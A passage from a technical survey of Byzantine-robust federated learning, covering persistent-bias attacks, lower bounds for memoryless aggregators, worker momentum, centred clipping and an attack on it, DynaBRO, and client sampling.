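Take a model with a single parameter $x$ and the loss $f(x) = \mu x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The number $\mu$ is the curvature, and a small $\mu$ means a shallow bowl. The gradient is $\mu x$. Suppose attackers shift the server's combined gradient by the same amount $b$ in every round:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(\mu x_t + b)$$

The parameter stops moving when $\mu x + b = 0$. It therefore settles at $-b/\mu$ instead of 0, and the excess loss is

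$$f(-b/\mu) = \frac{b^2}{2\mu}$$

Attackers whose updates stay within the noise of honest clients' gradients can add a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest client's gradient. If the bias is $b = \sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, the excess loss is $b^2/(2\mu) = \delta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$. For $\delta = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the bias is 0.45, the parameter settles at −4.5 and the excess loss is 1.

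The change in any single round is too small to look alarming, but the changes accumulate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first round moves the parameter from 0 to −0.045 and raises the loss by only 0.0001. After 100 rounds the parameter has moved 63% of the way to −4.5, and after 500 rounds more than 99%.

A lower learning rate delays the damage but doesn't reduce it, because $\eta$ does not appear in the final loss. By contrast, halving $\eta$ would halve the loss from random noise, which would be only about 0.025 at $\eta = 0.1$ even if the combined gradient were as noisy as a single client's. The damage also depends on the bias keeping the same direction from round to round. If the attackers reversed the sign of $b$ in every round, the parameter would swing between about −0.02 and 0.02, and the excess loss would be roughly 40,000 times smaller.

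Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, ran this comparison on a neural network. They tested the trimmed mean against "A little is enough", an attack that shifts each coordinate by a small multiple of the honest clients' standard deviation. The ordinary attack did serious damage, but training converged normally when they reversed the attack's sign every round. The cosine similarity between the ordinary attack's directions in consecutive rounds, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.94. The attackers hadn't coordinated this over time. The honest standard deviations change slowly during training, so an attack based on them keeps pointing in nearly the same direction.

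### Why rules without memory leave an error

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that a large class of methods can't avoid this kind of error. A method is permutation-invariant if its result stays the same when the clients' updates trade places, with a new shuffle in each round. Every memoryless rule that treats clients alike belongs to this class, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such method there is a training problem on which

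$$\mathbb{E}\,f(x_T) - f(x^*) \ge C\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $x_T$ is the model after $T$ rounds, $x^*$ is the best model and $C$ is a constant. The honest clients in this problem all have the same data distribution, and their gradients are correct on average, with independent noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$. The attackers know everything the honest clients compute. The proof also needs enough clients for the number of rounds, namely $4(1 + \ln T) \le \delta n$.

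The proof constructs two problems that the server can't tell apart, shown here for 25 clients and the numbers above. In the first problem, nobody attacks. Each client's gradient is usually $\mu x$, but with probability 1/30 it is $\mu x - 5.48$. The average gradient is $\mu x - 0.18$, so the best parameter value is 1.83. In the second problem, honest gradients are always $\mu x$ and the best value is 0, but five clients are malicious. They imitate the randomness of the first problem, so in a typical round, between zero and two of them send $\mu x - 5.48$ and every other client sends $\mu x$.

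A server that ignores which client sent each value receives the same collection of values in both problems, so it has to give the same answer. If it answers 0.91, halfway between the two best values, the excess loss is about 0.04 in each problem, and any other answer is worse in one of them. This loss is much lower than the loss of 1 in the earlier example, but it depends on $\delta$, $\sigma$ and $\mu$ in the same way.

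The imitation fails if the first problem produces more than five unusual gradients in any round, since there are only five attackers. The proof's condition on $n$ makes this unlikely, and for 1,000 rounds it requires about 160 clients. This condition is conservative, since by direct calculation the attackers have an 87% chance of keeping up the imitation for 1,000 rounds with 25 clients.

The error grows as $\mu$ shrinks because a gradient error of $b$ moves the point where training settles a distance $b/\mu$ from the true minimum. With $\mu = 0.01$, the loss in the first example would be 10. Neural networks don't have a single curvature, so theorems about them usually state the error as the squared length of the true gradient. At $x = -b/\mu$ the true gradient is $-b$, and its square is $\delta\sigma^2$, or 0.2, for any $\mu$.

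The server can tell the two problems apart by keeping a record of each client's past gradients. In the first problem, every client sends the unusual gradient about once in 30 rounds. In the second, each attacker sends it about once in six rounds and the honest clients never do. If the server kept $x$ fixed and averaged each client's gradients over several hundred rounds, all 25 averages in the first problem would be near $\mu x - 0.18$. In the second, 20 would be exactly $\mu x$ and five would be near $\mu x - 0.91$. The median of the 25 averages would be about right in both problems. This works only if the attackers stay the same, because if malicious behaviour moved from client to client, all the clients would have similar records.

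The memory has to be kept separately for each client. A server that averages its own past aggregates is still permutation-invariant, so the lower bound applies to it. Özfatura and colleagues cite earlier experiments consistent with this, in which momentum on the clients made existing defences more robust but momentum on the server did not.

### Worker momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed is worker momentum. Each honest client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average in place of the latest gradient:

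$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_i(x_{t-1}) + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

Here $g_i(x_{t-1})$ is client $i$'s gradient at the current model, and $\beta$ is the share of the old average that the client keeps. The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients, which is ten for $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.99$. The server then applies a robust rule and updates the model:

$$\hat{m}_t = \mathrm{AGG}(m_{1,t}, \dots, m_{n,t}), \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta\,\hat{m}_t$$

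An honest client's noise is independent from one round to the next, and much of it therefore cancels in the running average. The variance of the noise that remains settles at $\sigma^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. A constant offset doesn't cancel, because the running average of $b, b, b, \dots$ is $b$. An attacker's offset as large as the typical honest noise therefore stands out in the running average, even though it blends in during any single round.

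| $\beta$ | Standard deviation of honest updates | An offset of 1, in honest standard deviations | Excess loss if attackers hide in the remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.005 |

The last column continues the example with $\delta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Attackers can send whatever they like, averaged or not, but to stay among the honest updates they have to make their offset smaller, and the lasting damage falls with the square of the offset.

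Longer averages have two drawbacks. First, they include gradients from older models, which may no longer be accurate. The theory therefore ties $\beta$ to the learning rate $\eta$ by setting $1-\beta = 8L\eta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves. A client that averages over more rounds must use a lower learning rate, so that the model doesn't move far during those rounds. Second, the averages need time to settle. In the theory, each client's first average is its first gradient, with all its noise. With $\beta = 0.99$, that first gradient still dominates the bound on the spread between honest clients after 50 rounds, and its effect takes several hundred rounds to fade.

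Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum removes the error floor when the server combines it with any rule that is robust in the sense of their definition, with an expected squared error of at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$. The loss must be smooth but needn't be convex. Ignoring constants, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert^2 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

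This goes to zero as $T$ grows, whereas in the example without memory the squared gradient stayed at 0.2. Without attackers, the formula gives the best possible rate for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. With attackers, reaching the same accuracy takes about $1 + \delta n$ times as many rounds, which is six times as many for 25 clients with five attackers and 201 times for 1,000 clients with 200 attackers. As in a single round, adding clients doesn't shrink the $\delta$ term.

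In a faster variant from the same paper, each client computes the gradient of the same batch at both the current and the previous model in each round, and uses the difference to bring its old average up to date. The bound then falls as $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, but the method requires a second gradient per round and a stronger smoothness assumption. Honest clients can also reduce their noise without momentum. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) traces this idea to Byrd-SAGA, a 2020 method in which clients use stored gradients of individual examples to cancel sampling noise, and the server takes the geometric median.

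Like larger batches, these methods do not reduce the differences between clients' data. If these differences have a size of 0.5 in the example, attackers who hide among them can sustain a bias with $b^2 = 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, which leaves an excess loss of 0.25 even with perfect noise reduction. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) also describes how heterogeneous data makes clients' momentum vectors drift apart during training, which can weaken or break the robust rule.

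### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also wanted a rule that satisfied their definition without the troubles of the median and Krum on lopsided data. Their answer, centred clipping, starts from a guess $v$ at the honest average and limits how far each client can pull it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

The server normally uses the previous round's aggregate as its guess and applies the formula once. It leaves an update unchanged if it is within distance $\tau$ of the guess. Otherwise, it shortens the difference between the update and the guess to length $\tau$, so a single client can move the result by at most $\tau/n$.

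In the earlier example, nine honest clients send values from 0.92 to 1.08 and the attacker sends 1,000. If the previous aggregate was 0.9 and $\tau = 0.5$, no honest update is clipped. The honest clients' differences from 0.9 add up to 0.9, the attacker's difference is clipped to 0.5, and the new aggregate is 0.9 + 1.4/10 = 1.04. Ordinary norm clipping with the same limit returned 0.5.

A bad starting guess needs more passes. From −4, all ten clients pull the guess upwards by the maximum, which moves it only 0.5 per pass, so it takes about ten passes to get near 1. Worker momentum also helps because running averages change slowly, so the previous aggregate is usually a good starting guess.

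The guarantee for centred clipping is weaker than these examples suggest. It holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and its constant $c$ is 4,000. With two attackers among 25 clients, the resulting convergence bound allows for about 8,000 times as many rounds as training without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The proof also sets $\tau$ using the honest spread and the malicious fraction, neither of which is available to a server.

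One experiment compared centred clipping with Safeguard, which also uses history and removes suspicious clients. Four of ten clients behaved honestly until round 2,000 and then sent random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$. Safeguard chooses which clients to exclude using information from earlier rounds, so it applied the enormous updates once before removing the senders, and the model never recovered. Centred clipping withstood the attack even without momentum.

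### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test the combination, Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. They compared centred clipping with the median, geometric median, trimmed mean and Krum, using momentum coefficients $\beta$ = 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The attacks included "A little is enough" and inner-product manipulation, in which attackers send the honest average reversed and scaled down. Momentum generally helped every rule, most of all against these two attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost every test and nearly matched training without attackers.

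They published these results as curves. Özfatura and colleagues later used almost the same set-up and reported the accuracies as numbers. The table gives their results for five malicious clients out of 25, with similar data on every client.

| Rule | "A little is enough", $\beta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = 0.9 | $\beta$ = 0.99 | Inner-product manipulation, $\beta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = 0.9 | $\beta$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
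| Centred clipping, $\tau$ = 1 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 83.9% |

With five attackers, the two groups agree. Momentum more than doubled the accuracy of centred clipping against the "A little is enough" attack. The trimmed mean did nearly as well with $\beta = 0.99$, which suggests that momentum accounts for more of the improvement than the choice of clipping.

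The effect of more attackers is less clear. The main text by Karimireddy and colleagues gives 11 malicious clients for inner-product manipulation and five for the other attacks, but their appendix gives 11 for all of them. The attack strength they list for "A little is enough" also matches its formula's result for 11. The number makes little difference for inner-product manipulation. Özfatura and colleagues found that centred clipping with $\beta = 0.99$ reached 83.1% with ten attackers and 82.4% with 12, compared with 13.0% and 8.8% without momentum. But against "A little is enough", clipping with the same momentum reached only 56.7% with ten attackers and 40.0% with 12. If Karimireddy and colleagues did use 11 for this attack, their finding of almost no damage conflicts with the later result.

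The two groups also disagree about the clipping radius. Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and found that accuracy was stable. Özfatura and colleagues found that training was more prone to diverge with a radius of 10 or more, and that when clients had different data, a radius of 0.1 combined with $\beta = 0.99$ failed even without attackers. At that setting, the running averages are probably small and the radius even smaller, so the server hardly learns from its clients.

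### An attack built around the clipping centre

Özfatura and colleagues mainly object that attackers can predict the point from which centred clipping measures distance. Earlier attacks add an offset to the current honest average $\bar{m}_t$, while the server clips around the previous aggregate $\hat{m}_{t-1}$. This mismatch protects the server. Suppose the honest average is 3 away from the clipping centre, and an attacker adds an offset of 1 at right angles. The malicious update is then 3.16 from the centre. With $\tau = 1$, the server shortens this distance to 1, which leaves a component of 0.95 towards the honest average and only 0.32 in the harmful direction. An attacker who starts from the clipping centre can use the full length of 1 in the harmful direction without being clipped.

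Attackers can calculate the centre from the models that the server sends out:

$$\hat{m}_{t-1} = \frac{x_{t-2} - x_{t-1}}{\eta}$$

They need to know the learning rate, which Özfatura and colleagues say is easy to predict. Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, has three steps. The attacker mixes the previous aggregate with the current honest average. It then takes the vector of all ones, $\mathbf{1}$, and subtracts the part that points along this mixture, which leaves a direction at right angles to it. Finally, it adds an offset of length $z$ in that direction to the clipping centre. With the default settings,

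$$r_t = 0.9\,\hat{m}_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{m}_t, \qquad q_t = \mathbf{1} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\cdot r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^2}\,r_t, \qquad a_t = \hat{m}_{t-1} + z\,\frac{q_t}{\lVert q_t\rVert}$$

where $a_t$ is the vector that every malicious client sends. Momentum makes $r_t$ change slowly, so $q_t$ also keeps nearly the same direction and the offsets add up. The poisoned aggregate then becomes the next clipping centre, and the attackers start from there. If the honest updates lie within the clipping radius, the offset in the aggregate settles at $\delta z/(1-\delta)$, which is 0.25 for $\delta = 0.2$ and $z = 1$.

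With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the cosine similarity to the previous aggregate was 0.27 for malicious updates and only 0.04 for honest ones, so a server that checked for updates with unusual directions would have flagged the honest clients before the attackers.

The next table shows the accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10, again with five malicious clients out of 25.

| Rule | Similar data, $\beta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = 0.9 | $\beta$ = 0.99 | Different data, $\beta$ = 0 | $\beta$ = 0.9 | $\beta$ = 0.99 |
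|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, $\tau$ = 1 | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 19.6% | 23.6% | 26.4% |
| Geometric median | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 28.6% | 34.4% | 32.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 57.6% | 53.9% | 49.3% |

Centred clipping, which did best in the original tests, was the worst of the three in five of the six columns. The radius was a fair choice, because Karimireddy and colleagues' own scaling rule reduces their default of 100 to 1 when $\beta = 0.99$. Momentum still helped when the data were similar. Without it, a single attacker reduced centred clipping to 60.4%. With $\beta = 0.99$, centred clipping reached 85.1% against one attacker, 79.6% against two and 65.9% against three.

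The default attack uses the honest average, so the attackers must know or predict the honest updates. A weaker version works without this information. When Özfatura and colleagues left out the honest average and relied only on what the server sends to everyone, accuracy under centred clipping with $\beta = 0.99$ was 57.0%, compared with 49.3% for the full attack in the same series of tests.

These results don't contradict the convergence theorem. Five attackers out of 25 exceed the 10% that the guarantee for centred clipping allows. Two out of 25 is within that limit, but the bound has a constant of 4,000, which makes it almost uninformative for these 6,250-round runs. The theorem shows that the error eventually disappears under suitable settings, not that a normal amount of training will produce a useful model.

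### Sequential clipping and later work

Özfatura and colleagues repair centred clipping by making the clipping centre hard to predict. In their method, sequential centred clipping, the server sorts clients by the cosine similarity of their updates to the previous aggregate and divides them into clusters, for example three. It draws one client at random from each cluster to form each small bucket. It then averages the first bucket, clips that average around the old centre and uses the result as the centre for the second bucket, and so on. An attacker doesn't know which bucket it will be in, and all centres after the first depend on the random draw. Attackers who send identical updates also tend to land in the same cluster, so each bucket gets at most one of them.

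In their CIFAR-10 tests, this rule with $\beta = 0.9$ came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. They give no convergence proof, and none of the attacks they tried was redesigned to exploit the new rule. They acknowledge that attackers who stay near the honest average, as in "A little is enough", may end up in several clusters, so that some buckets contain more than one attacker. Another weakness follows from the formula. If a bucket's average lies within the clipping radius, the centre moves all the way to it, so with a large radius the last bucket alone determines the result. One attacker among that bucket's three clients then has a third of the weight.

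Worker momentum has lasted better than centred clipping. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, call momentum crucial because a robust rule alone can't separate a slow malicious drift from honest noise, and they adapt it to rounds in which only some clients take part. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) analyses training with and without momentum in one framework. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends the idea to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises momentum before each step, and uses the geometric median to combine the clients' momentum.

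Researchers still often use centred clipping as a point of comparison, but they no longer treat it as safe against an attacker who knows how it works. In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) repeat that it fails when attackers adapt to its centre. They give every honest client momentum to make the attacker's task harder, but their attack still lowers accuracy by up to 55% when clients have similar data. They tested the attack on eight defences, including centred clipping but not their own sequential version of it.

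## Theory of changing conditions: switching attackers, client sampling and drifting data

Worker momentum removes small persistent biases, but its proof holds only if the same clients are malicious throughout, every client takes part in every round, and the data stay the same. Deployed systems often break these conditions, and a client's past updates then predict its present behaviour less well.

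### How a running average goes stale

Suppose a client's data change so that its honest gradient rises by $v$ in every round, on top of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A running average with parameter $\beta$ gives weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$ to the gradient from $k$ rounds ago, so the average age of its contents is

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} k\,(1-\beta)\beta^k = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The running average therefore lags $v\beta/(1-\beta)$ behind the current gradient. In return, it multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$.

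| $\beta$ | Lag | Share of noise left | Weight a message keeps after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9v$ | 0.23 | 35% |
| 0.99 | $99v$ | 0.07 | 90% |

The best $\beta$ depends on how fast the data drift. With $\sigma = 1$ and $v = 0.01$, the typical error is about 0.25 at $\beta = 0.9$. At $\beta = 0.99$ it is 0.99, about the same as with no averaging at all. If the drift is ten times slower, $\beta = 0.99$ wins by 0.12 to 0.23. For $\beta$ close to 1, the squared error is roughly $v^2/(1-\beta)^2 + \sigma^2(1-\beta)/2$, which is smallest at

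$$1-\beta = \left(\frac{4v^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

This gives a window $1/(1-\beta)$ of about 14 rounds for the faster drift and 63 for the slower one. In the theory of worker momentum, a lower learning rate keeps the lag small by slowing the model, but it doesn't slow the drift in the data. A robust rule doesn't help either, because all the honest averages it receives are out of date.

Old errors persist in the same way. Suppose a faulty client computes a gradient of 1,000 in one round and then behaves honestly. With $\beta = 0.9$, its running average jumps by 100, is still 35 too high ten rounds later, and takes 44 rounds to come within 1 of the correct value. With $\beta = 0.99$, the jump is only 10, but coming that close again takes 230 rounds.

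### Attackers that change places

No method converges if different clients can be malicious in every round. In the earlier example with 25 clients, records on each client could reveal the five attackers only because they were the same five in every round. If the attackers instead pick the senders at random from all 25 clients each round, every client sends the unusual gradient equally often, just as if nobody were attacking, so the records no longer help identify the attackers.

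Worker momentum can fail with far fewer switches. Dorfman and colleagues divide the clients into three groups that take turns being malicious, with each turn lasting a third of the momentum window, or about 33 rounds when $\beta = 0.99$. The malicious group shifts its running averages by a vector $a$ and holds them there. After its turn it computes honest gradients again, but its averages still contain 51% of $a$ when its next turn begins 67 rounds later. From the second cycle on, every client's average is off by at least about half of $a$, in the same direction. No robust rule can remove an error that all its inputs share, and the attackers can make $a$ as large as they like.

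Since the theory sets $1-\beta$ at about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ rounds, this attack needs only about $3\sqrt{T}$ switches. Dorfman and colleagues simulated it on a two-parameter quadratic problem for 3,000 rounds. Under the rotating attack, the error of the coordinate-wise median levelled off at a value that grew with the strength of the attack. The error showed no such relationship when one client was malicious throughout. The attack depends on a client keeping its corrupted average after it becomes honest. A client that knew it had been compromised could start a new average, but a client with an intermittent fault may never detect the fault.

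### Averaging within a round

Dorfman and colleagues propose DynaBRO, in which clients reduce their gradient noise within a round instead of across rounds. The simplest way to do this would be for every client to average many gradients at the current model, but their theory would require about $T$ gradients per round, or $T^2$ over all of training. DynaBRO uses multi-level Monte Carlo to get nearly the same reduction in bias from about $\log T$ gradients per round on average.

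In each round, the server draws a number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients at the same model. The server then applies its robust rule three times: to the clients' first gradients, to their averages over the first $2^{J-1}$ gradients, and to their averages over all $2^J$. With $\hat g_0$, $\hat g_{J-1}$ and $\hat g_J$ for the three results, the server uses

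$$g = \hat g_0 + 2^J\,(\hat g_J - \hat g_{J-1})$$

or just $\hat g_0$ if $2^J$ is greater than $T$. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing that $J$, so in expectation the differences form a chain in which all but the last term drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,g = \mathbb{E}\,\hat g_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{j_{\max}} \mathbb{E}\,(\hat g_j - \hat g_{j-1}) = \mathbb{E}\,\hat g_{j_{\max}}$$

For 1,000 rounds, $j_{\max}$ is 9. On average, $g$ is therefore as accurate as if every client had averaged 512 gradients, although the expected number each client computes is at most 14.5.

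In the earlier example with $\delta = 0.2$, attackers hide in the noise of honest clients' gradients and shift a single-gradient aggregate by 0.45. If clients average $2^j$ gradients, there is less noise to hide in and the shift falls to $0.45/\sqrt{2^j}$. The estimate is then off by $0.45 + 2 \times (0.32 - 0.45) = 0.19$ when $J = 1$, by 0.08 when $J = 2$ and by −3.7 when $J = 9$, which happens once in 512 rounds. Averaged over all draws of $J$, the error is 0.02, so the bias nearly disappears, but the estimate is occasionally far off and its variance grows with $\log T$.

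DynaBRO uses no gradients from earlier rounds, so a client that was malicious in the last round and is honest in this one does no harm. The set of malicious clients can change between rounds any number of times. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns attackers who can change after every gradient. DynaBRO needs each client to stay either honest or malicious for a whole round, during which the client computes at least two gradients.

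A switch in the middle of a round is more serious. If each client is malicious for part of the round, all their averages may be corrupt, and the server then multiplies the difference between two corrupt aggregates by $2^J$. Dorfman and colleagues add a fail-safe filter, which accepts the correction only if

$$\lVert \hat g_J - \hat g_{J-1} \rVert \le (1+\sqrt{2})\,\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{CV}{\sqrt{2^J}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{8\ln(16n^2T)}, \qquad \gamma = 2\kappa + \frac{1}{n}$$

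and otherwise falls back on $\hat g_0$. Here $V$ is the farthest any honest gradient can be from the true gradient, and $\kappa$ is the error coefficient of the robust rule. The limit shrinks at the same rate as the noise in honest averages. If nobody switches during a round, the filter rejects a valid correction with probability at most $1/(2nT)$.

Let $S$ be the number of rounds with a switch in the middle. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the shape of the loss, the guarantee is

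$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(x_t) \rVert^2 \lesssim V\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{T}} + V^2\gamma\,\frac{S}{T}$$

The switches don't slow convergence as long as $S$ is at most about $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$. With $\gamma$ near 1, that limit is 100 rounds out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to $S$, but it still goes to zero if $S$ grows more slowly than $T$.

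Because of its constants, this result is informative only for very long training. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and 1,000 rounds, a single switching round adds at least $10V^2$ to the full bound, even with the best possible robust rule. The theorem also requires every honest gradient to be within $V$ of the true one, not just close on average, and all clients to draw from the same data distribution. Dorfman and colleagues acknowledge that applying their approach directly to clients with different data gives suboptimal bounds.

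In a second version of DynaBRO, the server doesn't need to know the malicious fraction. It looks for an update that has more than half of all updates close to it, and averages all updates within a set distance of that one. It also adapts the learning rate to the gradients it has seen. The server must still know $V$, and this version tolerates fewer switching rounds, about $\sqrt{\gamma' T}$, where $\gamma' = 32\delta^2 + 1/n$. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether adaptive methods are inherently less robust to switching.

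### How much history each method uses

Dorfman and colleagues compare DynaBRO's memory with that of three older approaches. The table adds the approximate window for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Gradients per client | History window | Window for $T$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD (2018) | $T$ | all $T$ rounds | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD (2020) | $T$ | $T^{5/8}$ | 316 |
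| Worker momentum | $T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 |
| DynaBRO | $T \log T$ | $\log T$ on average | 13 |

ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD both keep running statistics on each client and use medians to decide which clients are honest. ByzantineSGD is for convex problems and never discards its statistics. SafeguardSGD also covers non-convex problems and resets its statistics at the end of each window, so it can withstand a change in which clients are attackers if the change happens at a reset. Dorfman and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect attackers to switch only at resets.

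An experiment on MNIST compared DynaBRO with worker momentum, using 17 clients, eight of them malicious. A new random set of eight became malicious every $K$ rounds. The attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, and the server used the trimmed mean. All methods computed the same total number of gradients. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every $K$ from 5 upwards. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ still did well at $K = 20$, but with $\beta = 0.99$ it failed at $K = 100$. These results are roughly consistent with the length of momentum's averaging window, which is about $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds.

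In a second test, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, each client had a fixed chance per round of turning malicious for a set number of rounds. With a 1% chance and a duration of ten rounds, about a tenth of clients were malicious at any time, and momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO. When the duration was 50 rounds or the chance was 5%, between a third and two fifths of clients were malicious at any time. Some rounds then had a malicious majority, and DynaBRO did much better than momentum.

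These tests support using a short memory when attackers switch often. They provide little evidence about the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee, because Dorfman and colleagues ran them without the fail-safe filter and used standard attacks that were not designed to exploit the factor $2^J$.

### Samples with too many attackers

Random sampling changes who is malicious from the server's point of view, even if no client ever changes its behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round. The chance of drawing at least five malicious clients is

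$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 2.5\%$$

Five malicious clients in a sample of ten are enough to break the median. Over 100 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 92%. A robust rule that needs an honest majority is therefore very likely to fail at some point, even though 80% of all clients are honest.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server must sample to avoid this. They analyse FedRo, which is federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. The server samples $\hat n$ clients and sets the rule to tolerate $\hat f$ Byzantine ones, with $\hat f/\hat n$ between $\delta$ and 1/2. With probability at least $p$, no round in $T$ has more than $\hat f$ Byzantine clients if

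$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat f/\hat n,\ \delta)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

or if the server samples everyone. $D$ measures how unlikely it is to draw a share $a$ of malicious clients when the true share is $b$. A suitable $\hat f$ always exists once the sample reaches

$$\hat n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D(1/2,\ \delta)} \right\rceil + 2$$

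For 500 rounds and $p = 0.99$, that is 26 clients when 10% are malicious, 57 when 20% are, and about 600 when 40% are. The number doesn't depend on population size and grows only with the logarithm of $T$. At $\delta = 0.2$, a server that draws a few hundred phones per round from a population of millions would satisfy the condition, but one that draws ten from a pool of 100 would not.

The formula is somewhat cautious. In a test by Allouah and colleagues with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the number the formula requires. But a sample that just meets the minimum gives a weak guarantee. In another test, 15 of 150 clients were malicious and the server sampled 26 per round, so the rule had to tolerate 11 malicious clients. By the lower bound $f/(n-2f)$, any such rule has an error coefficient $\kappa$ of at least 11/4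 = 2.75. If all 150 clients had taken part, the lower bound would have been 0.125.

Larger samples help up to a point. Once $\hat n$ reaches roughly

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-\delta)^2},\ \frac{3}{\delta}\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}$$

the malicious share that the rule must tolerate is within a constant factor of $\delta$, and sampling more clients no longer improves the order of the error that attackers cause. For $\delta = 0.2$ and 500 rounds, this happens at 186 clients. Ordinary federated averaging has no such plateau, because more clients always reduce the sampling noise.

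FedRo also lets each client take $K$ training steps before it replies. Its error never falls to zero, and the part that remains after many rounds is of order

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + G^2\right)$$

where $G^2$ is the same limit on heterogeneity as in the single-round theory. An update with $K$ steps is roughly a sum of $K$ noisy gradients, so the noise partly cancels and attackers have less room to hide. Going from one step to ten cuts the noise term by a factor of ten but leaves $G^2$ unchanged. The result holds only if the client's learning rate is at most about $1/(16LK)$, with $L$ the limit on how fast gradients change. Otherwise the local models drift too far apart. An earlier analysis had concluded that the error grows with $K$. When Allouah and colleagues increased $K$ from 5 to 35 and lowered the learning rate to match, accuracy improved against the stronger attacks.

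The $\sigma^2/K$ term arises because the method keeps no information from earlier rounds. Worker momentum would remove it in theory, but Allouah and colleagues consider momentum impractical when the server samples a small fraction of a large population, because a client may take part only a few times.

### Keeping the last word of absent clients

Otsuka and colleagues use memory to solve the sampling problem. Their method, DeMoA, stores each client's latest running average on the server. In every round, the server applies its robust rule to all $n$ averages, some fresh and some stored. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the rule always receives 20 malicious inputs out of 100, even when most of the clients sampled that round are malicious.

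The server samples each client independently with probability $p$. The stored averages follow

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\alpha p)\,m_{i,t-1} + \begin{cases} \alpha\, g_i(x_{t-1}) & \text{if client } i \text{ is in the sample} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each client's average shrinks a little in every round, whether or not the client takes part. A simpler design would shrink an average only when its client replies. The expected value would be the same, but the amount of shrinking would be random, which would add a variance of $\alpha^2 p(1-p)\lVert m_{i,t-1}\rVert^2$ in each round.

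Since a client adds a new gradient in only a fraction $p$ of rounds, the effective window is $1/(\alpha p)$ rounds, or 100 rounds when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$. DeMoA therefore has the lag that DynaBRO was designed to avoid. When a malicious client turns honest, its corrupted average also stays on the server until the client has taken part often enough to dilute it. The proof doesn't cover either problem because it assumes a fixed set of malicious clients and unchanging data.

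Under these assumptions, the error that remains after many rounds is of order $\delta G^2$, the same as when everyone takes part. However, the theorem also limits the malicious fraction:

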